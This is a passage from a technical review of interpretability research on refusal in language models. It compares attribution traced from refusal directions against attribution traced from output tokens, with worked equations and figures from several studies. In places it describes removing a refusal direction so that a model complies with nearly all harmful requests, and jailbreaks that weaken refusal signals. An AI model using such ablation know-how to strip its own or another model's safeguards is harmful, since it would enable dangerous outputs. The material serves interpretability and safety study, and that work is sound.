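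Sparse autoencoder features suggest how the directions can be both different and related. The researchers found a small core of features that recurred across categories and many others that were specific to a few, such as one for legal disclaimers. Each direction would then be a different mixture of shared and specific features. If someone traces a refusal to give legal advice using a direction calculated from the crime category, the mixture is wrong, and they may attribute the effects of professional-advice features to crime features.

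### What later layers do with the direction

Two directions can differ and still affect a reply through the same components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* compares three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: a difference in means and two that the researchers trained on example replies. The similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers ran the models with and without each vector and scored how much each connection between later components contributed to the change in the reply.

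About a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect on the models' word choices. The important connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and those found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Random sets of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10%. These results are the best reply to the objection from geometry, because they show that vectors with low cosine similarity needn't cause refusals through different mechanisms.

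Similar steering results are a poor reason to swap one direction for another as the target of attribution. They only cover what happens after the direction, while attribution works backwards from it. Two vectors that have the same effect on later layers could have quite different causes. A trained vector could even be very effective at producing refusals when the model never writes much along it on its own.

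The researchers also examined how attention heads pass the vector on. When they steered with the difference-in-means vector but held all attention patterns at their unsteered values, the steering effect fell by 8.83% on average across three models (the two above and Qwen 3 8B). Holding the information that the heads copied at its unsteered values reduced the effect by 64%. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to that information reduced it by 47%, and removing the vector's direct input to the MLP layers reduced it by about 45%. So steering mostly changes what heads copy and what MLPs compute, and has little effect on where heads attend.

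This result gives mild support to using attribution graphs, which freeze attention patterns, but it may not hold for ordinary refusals because the researchers added the same vector at every token. In a normal prompt, the signal may be strong at a few tokens and absent from the rest, so where a head attends would matter much more.

To see what the heads turned the vector into, the researchers compared each head's output with the model's output vectors for words. One head in Gemma consistently produced a vector close to those for words like "forbidding" and "prohibition". Other heads produced vectors close to those for words about harm. One of the trained vectors looked like nonsense when compared with words directly, yet several heads converted it into vectors recognisably related to refusing. A direction that looks meaningless by itself can therefore still be a good one. The researchers didn't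 look closely at what the MLP layers do, and they tested only one steering layer per model.

### Hedging, politeness and the opening word

A direction that predicts refusals may represent how refusals are worded. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusals caused by missing knowledge rather than by harmful requests. Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly and 402 wrongly. It refused the other 147, all about recent events, and nearly always began these refusals with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei trained a probe to distinguish refusals from wrong answers using the final activation before the reply.

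Kazei compared the probe's direction with sparse autoencoder features and found that the direction resembled a collection of style features: hedging about dates, official-sounding language, politeness and apology, and the opening word "As". The apology feature was active on 97% of the refusals, even though they didn't contain apologies.

Kazei then took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the opening-word feature's vector at the end of the prompt. This made a refusal opener the most likely first word of all 30 replies. Adding the apology feature's vector at the same strengths never made the model begin with "Sorry", but it did produce eight refusals that began with "There", so that feature had some effect. Kazei didn't test the hedging and politeness features in this way.

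Adding the probe's direction made nearly all of the replies begin like refusals, but only 30% became complete refusals. The others went on to answer the question, as in "As of 2024, the film was directed by...". Making the model start with "As", without changing its activations, led to complete refusals 37% of the time. The test had too few questions to distinguish these percentages. Adding the direction apparently had little more effect than supplying the first word. If so, the logit of "As" would have been a simpler and equally good target.

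The most important reply is that this direction came from the last layer, right before the model chooses a word. Kazei's result suggests that Arditi and colleagues were right to exclude the last layers from their search. In Gemma 2 2B, where Kazei used layer 19 of 26, moderate pushes turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. A much stronger push raised this to 87%. Kazei pushed only once, at the last token of the prompt, and a sustained push might produce more complete refusals. Kazei also did not test whether these refusals share a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

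The sparse autoencoder is another weak point. Its developers trained it on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and it captured only about half of the variance in the chat model's activations, so its division into styles may not match the one in the chat model.

If the division is roughly right, though, tracing from the probe's direction would spread credit across the causes of hedging, politeness and apology, many of which might not affect whether the model refuses. Tracing from the opening-word feature would give a clear answer, but only about why the model produces that word.

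A difference in means had another problem on the same questions. Its similarity to the probe's direction was 0.46, and it was close to words such as "current" and "currently", presumably because the refused questions were all about recent events. Recency may well be why the model refused. If so, recency should appear in the attribution as a cause, but including it in the target makes that result partly circular.

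### A signal repeated across layers

A refusal signal may not be in one place. In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replication, the model complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests when the experimenter removed each layer's own direction, and with 98 when the experimenter did the same but skipped layer 12. It also complied with 97 when the experimenter removed layer 12's direction everywhere. A keyword check had wrongly flagged the few remaining responses as refusals.

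The replication also measured how likely the replies were to begin with a refusal. The score was −3.67 after removing layer 12's direction at every layer, and −0.98 after removing each layer's own direction. If these are log-odds, as in the original experiment, they correspond to probabilities of about 2.5% and 27%. Removing the same direction at every layer therefore made an opening refusal less likely than removing a slightly different one at each layer, although the complete replies hardly differed.

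The result of skipping layer 12 is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. The residual stream carries the signal from layer 12 to layer 13, where the experimenter removes it, so only the components in between can use it. The experiment shows that this isn't enough to cause a refusal, but it doesn't show that later layers could produce the signal again by themselves. A researcher could test that by removing the direction up to layer 12 and leaving the later layers alone.

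The signal also seems to be redundant within a layer. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, randomly setting about 40% of a steering vector's numbers to zero left most of its effect intact. Choosing which numbers to zero by their measured effect raised that share to about 85% in Gemma and 96% in Llama. This redundancy doesn't count against using a direction, because a direction is already a weighted combination of many numbers. A stronger objection would be that no single combination works. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports something like this for Qwen models. No single direction scored above 0.73 at reading the decision, and none could steer it, while a full linear probe scored about 0.85. A model from another family was a counterexample.

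Copies of the same signal are less of a problem for attribution than separate signals, because a trace from layer 12 then misses only what later layers add independently. A researcher can check this by computing the projection at several later layers, using each layer's own direction, and measuring how much of it comes from components after layer 12.

Backup mechanisms are harder to find. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. These features contribute nothing to the original refusal, so it is correct to leave them out of an attribution. But someone who uses the attribution to predict what would stop the refusal will be wrong, because the backup features become active when the listed ones are suppressed.

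### Perceived harm or the choice to refuse

The most serious objection is that a refusal direction may partly measure whether a request seems harmful. Comparing harmful with harmless requests can't rule this out, because models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B answered, and harmless ones that they refused.

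They compared two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template that follows it. The template seems to affect refusal. When they left out the template tokens after the request, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests, down from 96%, and the other two models also refused less.

At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then scored each exceptional request by which average its activation $h$ was closer to:

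$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

At the end of the request, the activations grouped on average by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. A direction measured at the end of the request would therefore mostly track whether the request was harmful, even if the researcher called it a refusal direction.

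This grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. To harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", they added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". On an ordinary request, steering along either direction could make the model refuse.

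The test is clever because steering along the two directions has opposite effects, but it is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might have produced the word regardless of how the model assessed the request. The change to "Certainly" is harder to explain unless the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of harm.

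They also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without removing the signal for harm, which fits the older Vicuna results.

Arditi and colleagues derived the usual refusal direction in a way that should limit how much it represents harm. They took it from template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses, and they chose it by its effect on replies. But it probably still represents harm to some extent, since *What Drives Representation Steering?* found that attention heads turn refusal vectors into words for harm as well as words for refusing.

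Harm is often a real cause of a refusal, so features for harm should appear in the trace. But if the target direction partly represents harm, those features get credit for raising that part directly, as well as for any effect they had on refusing. They would get credit for raising the harm part even if the model didn't refuse a request that seemed harmful.

#### Separating the two

A researcher with examples of all four combinations can calculate a cleaner direction. Let HR and HA be the average activations on harmful requests that the model refused and answered, and let BR and BA be the same for benign requests. The usual comparison is approximately HR − BA. Comparing refused with answered requests inside each group, and then averaging, gives

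$$r_{\text{refuse}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{HR} - \text{HA}) + (\text{BR} - \text{BA})\big].$$

Suppose the first number in an activation increases with harm and the second with refusing. The average activations might be (2, 3) for harmful requests the model refuses, (2, 1) for harmful requests it answers, (0, 3) for benign requests it refuses and (0, 1) for benign requests it answers. The usual comparison subtracts the average for answered benign requests from the average for refused harmful ones, giving (2, 2), which has equal harm and refusal components. The balanced comparison subtracts answered from refused within each kind of request and averages the two differences, giving (0, 2), which has no harm component.

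Suitable examples of the exceptions are hard to find. A well-trained model answers few plainly harmful requests, and those it does answer may be unusual in other ways, for instance because they use a jailbreak. The balanced direction would then include a difference between ordinary and jailbreak phrasing. For the request about the colleague's phone, it would be better to collect borderline requests about privacy, where the model refuses some and answers others that seem about as harmful.

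### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the reply. Suppose two numbers in an activation are both 1 on every refused request and 0 on every answered one, but later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second number is always right, but changing that number doesn't change the reply. Tracing back from it would explain how the model computed something irrelevant to the refusal. A probe that weights both numbers equally, along (0.71, 0.71), is also always right, but pushing the activation along that direction has only 71% of the effect of pushing the first number by the same amount.

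Kazei found a real case like this, in which two probes had similar accuracy but their directions affected the model very differently. Fitting the probe to activations from just before the model's final rescaling, instead of just after it, hardly changed its accuracy (88.9% compared with 89.4%). But pushing along the new direction made only 41% of wrong answers open like refusals, compared with 92% for the original direction at the same strength.

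A probe's high accuracy may not show that the activations contain anything beyond the wording of the prompt. A classifier that saw only the text of the questions predicted Qwen's refusals with 82.0% accuracy, 7.4 percentage points lower than the probe's. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was 2.2 points, which was within the variation between test sets. A probe for refusals over privacy might just detect the word "colleague". Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy should also report a text classifier's accuracy for comparison.

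Comparing the effects of steering along a direction and along random directions can show whether the model uses that direction. When Kazei pushed Qwen moderately away from refusing, only 6 to 12 of 30 refusals remained with each of three refusal directions, while 29 or 30 remained with the control directions. But a much stronger push along one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers. Large pushes in any direction can disrupt a model, so it is better to keep them smaller than the activation.

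Random directions are also an easy comparison to beat, because most of them have little to do with anything the model represents. A probe trained on the same prompts with shuffled labels, which Kazei included, is somewhat harder to beat. A direction for some other real difference between the prompts, such as topic or length, would be harder still. If a direction for length changes the refusal rate as much as the supposed refusal direction does, the result provides little evidence about refusal.

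Pushing a projection to an extreme value doesn't show that the model relied on its normal value. A closer test is to replace only the projection with its value on a matched prompt:

$$x' = x + (\hat r \cdot x_{\text{permitted}} - \hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

If the projection is 4.3 on the secret version of the phone request and 3.1 on the permitted one, replacing the first value with the second lowers the projection by 1.2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model now answers, the refusal depended on the projection. If it still refuses, the model may not use the direction, or the signal may also reach the reply through another layer or token. Repeating the replacement at all the template tokens and at several layers helps distinguish these cases.

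### Choosing a better target

The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate direction for each kind of refusal. This takes little extra work, since 32 prompts of each type gave stable directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. For the phone request, the researcher would trace from a direction calculated from privacy refusals, and could also trace from the mixed direction that works across categories. Features that score highly in both traces probably belong to the shared core, and those that appear only in the privacy trace may explain the particular reason or wording. The drawback is that the researcher must choose the categories in advance, even though the reason for the refusal may be what the user wants to know.

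Another remedy is to use a subspace (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a line. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span several refusal directions, then $QQ^\top x$ is the part of an activation $x$ inside the subspace. This part is a vector, but attribution needs a single number as its target. A researcher could trace from each column separately, but the choice of axes is arbitrary, and the individual columns may not mean anything.

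It seems more useful to let the two versions of the request pick out a direction inside the subspace:

$$u = \frac{QQ^\top (x_{\text{secret}} - x_{\text{permitted}})}{\lVert QQ^\top (x_{\text{secret}} - x_{\text{permitted}}) \rVert}$$

For example, suppose the two activations differ by (3, 4, 5) and the subspace contains only the first two coordinates. The part of the difference inside the subspace is (3, 4, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives $u$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection onto $u$ is then an ordinary attribution target, and the attribution has to explain why the two requests' projections differ by 5. Because $u$ depends on one pair of prompts, it needs its own causal test.

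Adding dimensions to a subspace never reduces how much of the difference it captures, even if the added dimensions have nothing to do with refusing. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random subspace of 11 dimensions captures about 0.3% of a vector's squared length on average. A refusal subspace should capture far more than that, and also more than a subspace built from unrelated differences between prompts. If adding a dimension doesn't improve the results of the causal tests, there is no reason to keep it.

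Random directions can also be used to check the attribution. Running the same calculation from 20 of them shows how large each feature's score tends to be by chance. Some features write such large vectors that they contribute to almost any direction, so it would be a mistake to present them as causes of refusal. If the secrecy feature scores 2.1 from the refusal direction and always between -0.2 and 0.2 from the random ones, its score is at least specific to the refusal direction.

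## Whether the two starting points find different causes

In some models, tracing from a direction and tracing from an output token probably lead back to the same features, so researchers could use whichever is easier. For example, the ten tokens that best matched Kazei's refusal probe for Qwen3-1.7B were all ways of writing "as", the usual first word of the model's refusals, so the two traces would be much alike. A direction from an earlier layer, before the model has determined its output, could have quite different causes.

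To test whether the two starting points lead to different causes, Palit and colleagues built two attribution graphs for each prompt. One started from the next token's logit and the other from the projection onto a probe's direction, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the graphs. None of their four concepts was refusal, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

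### Two graphs for each prompt

Palit and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For toxicity, they contrasted toxic sentences with polite rewordings of them. For sentiment, they used positive and negative film reviews. The reasoning set contrasted questions that require combining several facts with questions that need only one, and the truthfulness set contrasted true and false statements, such as ones giving Tokyo or Osaka as the capital of Japan. They calculated each direction as a difference in means from a balanced set of 10,000 examples, holding back a fifth to measure accuracy.

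They built the graphs at the belief point, where the projection rises most steeply, provided the probe there was nearly as accurate as the best one. The most accurate layer might only carry forward a concept the model had computed much earlier.

Both graphs kept only the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the target. Comparing the graphs gave three groups of features for each prompt: those only in the probe's graph, those only in the token's graph, and those in both. Palit and colleagues removed one group at a time and recorded the projection and whether the most likely next token changed. The averages for Gemma are below, with the percentage of changed tokens in brackets.

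| Concept (layer) | Normal projection | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

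Toxicity is the clearest case. Removing the probe-only features cut the projection from 102.5 to 41.3 but changed none of the next tokens, while removing the token-only features changed all of them and lowered the projection only to 101.8.

The difference between the causes is much less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the projection by less than a third and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Most of the projection depended on features in both graphs. This makes sense because a model can use the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan both to recognise a false statement and to continue the text.

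The reasoning result is hard to interpret because the projection was already negative on the test prompts. Palit and colleagues take this to mean that the probe was detecting the absence of reasoning, so removing its causes moved the projection up towards zero.

In Llama, toxicity followed the same pattern. The projection fell from 0.43 to −0.10, and no next tokens changed. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the projection from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as reducing its magnitude, but it ended further from zero. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect, leaving the projection at 0.11. There were only about 11 such features, because the chosen layer was almost at the start of the model. The probe there was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There was hardly any concept to trace, so this case is weak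 evidence on whether a concept and a token have different causes.

The experiments used 50 prompts per concept, so a result of no changed tokens is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (The truthfulness percentages can't come from exactly 50 prompts, since a quarter of 50 is 12.5. They would fit 100, the number in the other analyses.)

### Are knowing and saying separable?

Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying use distinct, causally separable circuits whose features barely overlap, but their counts suggest more overlap. In Gemma, the toxicity graphs had about 190 probe-only features and 166 shared ones, so 47% of the features in the probe's graph were also in the token's graph. For the other concepts, the figure was between 46% and 60%. For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features also changed the projection more than removing the probe-only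 features did.

With these prompts, the two starting points can be expected to find some different causes, because the next token needn't depend on the concept. It therefore isn't surprising that removing the concept's causes doesn't change the next token. For example, many continuations suit a film review equally well whether it was positive or negative, and a model can continue a harassment report with "removed" whatever the quoted message said.

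The way the groups were formed also makes separation likely. Suppose feature A adds 3 to the projection and 0.1 to the token's logit, feature B adds 0.1 to the projection and 3 to the logit, and feature C adds 2 to both. Pruning would keep A only in the probe's graph, B only in the token's graph, and C in both. Removing A would lower the projection by 3 and hardly affect the logit, as the attribution had already predicted. The same would happen if the two targets were the logits of two different words.

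The experiment is still a useful check, because attribution can be wrong, and here the features assigned to one target did mainly affect that target. But it supports only the claim that a probe's projection and a token's logit have some separate causes, not the larger claim about knowing and saying.

The order of the layers also guarantees part of the result. A feature in layer 20 can help choose the next token but can't affect a truthfulness projection at layer 14, so it has to be token-only, and removing it has to leave the projection unchanged. This matters less for toxicity, because only a few of Gemma's 26 layers come after the toxicity probe.

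A control with randomly chosen features would have helped, but Palit and colleagues don't report one. In Gemma, the token-only groups were about 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only groups, so removing them could have disrupted the model more just because they were larger. Whether the next token changes is also a crude measure. A change from "removed" to "deleted" counts as much as a change to a word that endorses the toxic message, and a fall in a token's probability from 90% to 50% may not count.

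The result doesn't show why a model made a decision. If the model writes "removed" with or without the toxicity features, those features explain how it represented the message but not why it responded as it did.

#### What the probe was measuring

Tracing from a probe can at least reveal what the probe responds to. Two features in Gemma's first layer explained much of the toxicity projection. One was active on insults about people's intelligence and the other on swear words and slurs, and each appeared in about half of the prompts. Palit and colleagues had paired each toxic sentence with a polite rewording to stop the probe relying on keywords. Pairing keeps the topic the same, but the rewording removes the offensive words, so those words are a large part of what separates the two sets. The trace suggests that the probe partly detected offensive words, which its 90% accuracy wouldn't have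 shown.

The same first-layer feature labeled as marking swear words and slurs was also the strongest predictor in the sentiment analysis, where it appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on good and bad reviews. In that analysis, Palit and colleagues describe it as marking the language of film reviews. At least one of the two labels is probably wrong or incomplete.

They also tried to predict a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graphs, using 35 measurements such as how much a few features dominate. In Gemma, the predictions ranked the probes well (a Spearman correlation of 0.91). In Llama, the correlation was 0.34 after they subtracted each concept's average accuracy, and its confidence interval included zero. Even a reliable predictor would only help find layers where a concept is easy to read, and the model may not use the concept in those layers.

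### What a refusal version would have to show

Refusals differ from these examples because the reply ought to depend on the direction. If the model refuses the phone request because of a signal along the refusal direction, the features that strengthen that signal also make a refusal more likely. Most of those features should then appear in a graph that starts from a refusing token. If the two starting points led to causes as clearly separate as they did for toxicity, that would suggest that either the direction or the opening token had little to do with the refusal.

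To find out which, a researcher would have to remove each group of features and read the complete replies.

| Features removed | If the model still refuses | If the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the direction's graph | The direction has causes that this refusal didn't depend on | The token trace missed causes of the refusal |
| Only in the token's graph | The token trace included causes of the wording | The direction trace missed causes of the refusal |

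Backup mechanisms could also keep the model refusing after the features are removed. So a useful test would be to add the same features to the permitted version of the request and see whether the model refuses.

The test needs a direction that controls refusals in the model being studied, and some models may not have one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, removing the refusal direction measured at the end of the prompt stopped only 4% of refusals on new requests. Removing another direction stopped 88%, but only by making the model incoherent.

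The test also needs a token target that follows the decision, which the "I can't" score of Habibi and colleagues did only moderately well. One alternative is to use every informative position in the reply. *What Drives Representation Steering?* does this for steered models. It gives the steered and unsteered versions of a model the same reply so far, and finds the set of positions $D$ where they prefer different next tokens, $y_i$ and $y_i^*$. Averaging the logit differences over those positions gives a single target:

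$$m = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \big[z_i(y_i) - z_i(y_i^*)\big]$$

With this target, a refusal that starts with an uninformative word still counts, because later words distinguish it from an answer. For a fair comparison, both graphs should use the same features and the same rule for dividing credit. The token-only group should also leave out features after the direction's layer.

### The nearest test on refusals

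No published study appears to have run this test on refusals. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) came closest in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, where they compared two ways of tracing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They scored connections between components, such as the one that carries an attention layer's output into a later MLP layer, instead of scoring features. They computed the scores with integrated gradients and collected the highest-scoring connections into circuits.

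One method traced directly from the refusing token's logit to the input. The other used the refusal direction at layer 15 to split the search in two, finding one circuit that produces the projection onto the direction and another that carries the activations from layer 15 to the output. To test a circuit, they kept the normal activations on its connections and gave every other connection its value from a run without the refusal direction. A circuit's faithfulness is

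$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{removed}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{removed}}},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing at the end of the prompt. For example, if $m$ is 5 normally, −12 without the direction and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 15/17, or 88%.

With 10,699 connections each, the two-part circuit had a faithfulness of 85.6% and the direct one 71.1%. The difference was larger when the model wrote complete replies. The model normally refused 98.4% of 64 harmful prompts, and 31.3% without the direction. It refused 90.6% with only the two-part circuit intact and 51.6% with only the direct circuit. The direct method needed 21,605 connections for a fully connected circuit of similar faithfulness.

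This is good evidence that using a direction can make the search more efficient, but it can't show that the two targets have different causes. Both searches compared a normal run with one that lacked the refusal direction. A cause of refusal that bypassed the direction would have been much the same in both runs, so neither search would have identified it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also don't report removing the connections that appeared in only one of the circuits. And the two-part circuit passes on the whole activation at layer 15, not just the projection, so some of its success may not depend on the direction.

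Another of their experiments tested whether the causes of the projection affect the reply. They took the 3,000 connections that scored highest for producing the projection and replaced their values with those from the run without the direction. The refusal rate fell from 93.8% to 20.3%, and the log-odds of an opening refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Doing the same to random sets of connections left the log-odds above 4.5. When they restored only the projection at layer 15, the log-odds returned to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. So in this model, the connections that produced the projection also affected the refusals, almost entirely through the projection. With toxicity in Gemma, by contrast, removing the probe-only features had no visible effect on the output.

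But this result depends on removing a direction everywhere, an artificial comparison that shows which connections carry the signal, not what in the request produced it. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a more natural comparison, instructing the model to be sycophantic in one run and not to be in another. Replacing the projection onto a sycophancy direction with its value from the run with the opposite instruction removed 29.7% of the difference in the model's preferences, while replacing everything except the projection removed 48.5%. A trace from that direction would therefore miss much of what made the model sycophantic. Comparing the secret and permitted versions of the phone request in the same way would show whether refusals have this problem too.

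### Using a direction to filter a token trace

A researcher can also combine the two starting points. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) first tried attribution patching from a token in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their target was the probability of a complying first token minus the probability of "I". In Gemma, many of the top features were unrelated to harm or refusal, such as features for "creativity" or "programming syntax". Yeo and colleagues think this happened because the scores depend entirely on the difference between two words, which needn't match the difference between refusing and complying.

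They then used the refusal direction to narrow down the candidates, keeping the ten features at each layer whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it. They ranked these features by importance, using the same token attribution, and selected the top 20 across all layers.

To compare methods, Yeo and colleagues reversed the selected features' activations on 300 harmful requests and checked whether the models stopped refusing. The combined method found effective features in both models. Choosing features only by their similarity to the direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Token attribution alone mostly did poorly, and they said this was because it considers only the first word of the reply.

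Yeo and colleagues produced the comparison run for attribution patching by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations, so even their token-only method relied on the direction, and the comparison doesn't fully separate directions from tokens. The choice of sparse autoencoder also mattered. Feature-based methods generally did better with the one for Llama, and Yeo and colleagues suggest that its design controls sparsity better. They also selected features on the same requests they used for testing, so the comparison doesn't show how well the features would work on new requests.

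In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) got good results from token targets in Gemma 3 1B by building attribution graphs from both refusing and complying first words. They used prompts where the model was about equally likely to refuse or comply. A badly chosen contrast between tokens may therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

A more serious drawback for attribution is that the filter can miss causes of refusal that don't point along the refusal direction. Suppose a feature for secrecy writes a vector perpendicular to the direction, and an attention head later turns it into a refusal signal. The filter would discard the secrecy feature even though it is a cause of the refusal. Yeo and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing candidates at every layer, which stops the layers nearest the refusal direction from filling the list.

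Some earlier causes still passed the filter. Yeo and colleagues treated features common to seven kinds of harmful request as refusal features, and those specific to certain kinds as harm features. Reversing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by 5% and 19%. But the harm features that passed the filter were, on average, nearly as similar to the refusal direction as the refusal features were (0.19 compared with 0.23). The test provides no evidence about harm features that didn't pass. It seems safer to rank earlier features by the gradient of the projection.

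### Refusals that a model decides early and writes late

The causes a trace finds can depend as much on where in the model it starts as on whether it starts from a direction or a token. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it replies. Most layers of this mixture-of-experts model have many small networks (experts) instead of one MLP, and send each token to only a few of them. The prompts were pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages.

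Kompella and Mahajan calculated a harm direction that separated harmful from harmless requests, using activations on the request. They also calculated a refusal direction that separated refusals from compliant replies, using activations at the point where the model gave its verdict. In the middle of the model, the harm directions for different languages were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.9 or more. But the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer.

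The difference between refusing and complying also grew, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last. Some of this growth may only reflect that activations generally get longer in later layers.

Two perpendicular directions can still be cause and effect. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 on harmful requests that the model had answered. Adding it in a single forward pass made a refusing token more likely at layer 10, but the effect had disappeared by the output. When they added it at every step of the model's response, the model refused 65% of the requests. The same treatment made it refuse 4% of harmless requests, and a random direction of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time.

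The effect was strongest when they added the direction between layers 5 and 10, and much weaker after layer 12. They infer that the model decides at around layers 11 and 12 whether to refuse or comply. It could also be that activations have larger norms in later layers, so adding a vector of the same size has less effect on them.

In a model like this, tracing back from the refusing token would mostly find the late components that write the refusal. Tracing back from the harm direction would show how the model recognised the harm. Neither trace alone would show how recognising the harm led to the refusal, because the link seems to run through the text the model writes in between. A researcher would have to trace some of those tokens too. Keeping only features similar to the refusal direction would also be risky here, since it could discard the harm signal that influences whether the model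 refuses.

#### One token, two answers

Kompella and Mahajan used two attribution methods to trace the refusal back from the refusing token's logit to what produces it. Direct logit attribution is direct projection applied to a logit, while gradient times activation also counts effects that pass through later layers.

| Component | Direct contribution | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, layer 17 | −3.0 | near 0 |
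| Experts, layer 18 | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| Attention, layer 18 | −2.0 | −8.9 |

The two methods agree on sign and location only for layer 18, although the paper reports this agreement without qualification. The largest direct contribution came from the experts in layer 17, to which the gradient method attributed almost nothing. Layer 18 may have cancelled most of what layer 17 wrote, in which case layer 17's total effect would be small. Cancellation can't explain why the two scores for the layer 18 experts differ by a factor of nearly four, because no later layer could cancel their output. That gap may arise because the methods treat the model's final rescaling differently.

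The disagreement was worse in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Direct attribution gave the attention layers almost no role in refusals, but the gradient method found that attention in layer 40 reduced refusal as strongly as the most important experts increased it (−10.2 compared with +10.2).

Interventions on Sarvam-30B partly support the attributions. Halving the output of layer 18's attention made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. However, cutting the output to a quarter had less effect (37%), and removing the individual heads identified by the attribution had none. For Qwen, Kompella and Mahajan report that weakening the opposing attention layer hardly affects fluency. They don't report whether it leads to more refusals, so it is unclear which method was right.

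The two methods found different causes even though both started from the same token in the same model. A fair comparison between a direction and a token therefore has to use the same method for both, as Palit and colleagues did.

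## What tracing has found about refusals, and how well it was tested

An attribution method always produces a list of possible causes, whether or not the refusal depended on them. Researchers who traced refusals differ widely in how they checked that list. Some changed the model and read its replies, some changed it but measured only whether the activations' projection onto the refusal direction moved, and some didn't change the model.

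### Features that would have caused a refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* came out of a two-week research sprint at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The researchers wrote three prompts they expected to be near the border between answering and refusing. For each prompt, they used the gradient of the refusal projection at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2b-it to rank sparse autoencoder features at layer 5.

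| Prompt | Five highest-ranked features |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination, pursuing, military attack |
| A wet lab experiment on a new bacteria | Death, infectious disease, medicine, complex causes and effects, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to transfer money for a service | Danger, scams, hiding, signs of poor quality, fakes |

Many of these features represent sinister readings of an innocent request. The researchers tested them by adding one feature at a time to the prompt's tokens, and the refusals usually matched the added feature. With the sexual content feature, the model refused to write a hugging strategy, saying it couldn't generate sexually explicit content. With the hiding feature, which responds to secrecy, it treated the question about the client as a question about hiding money. The hiding feature is the closest real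 counterpart to the secrecy feature in the phone example.

But the model had answered all three prompts before the researchers changed anything, so the experiments show what would have made it refuse, which may differ from what causes its ordinary refusals. The researchers left for future work the prompts that the model already refuses, where saturation may weaken the gradient.

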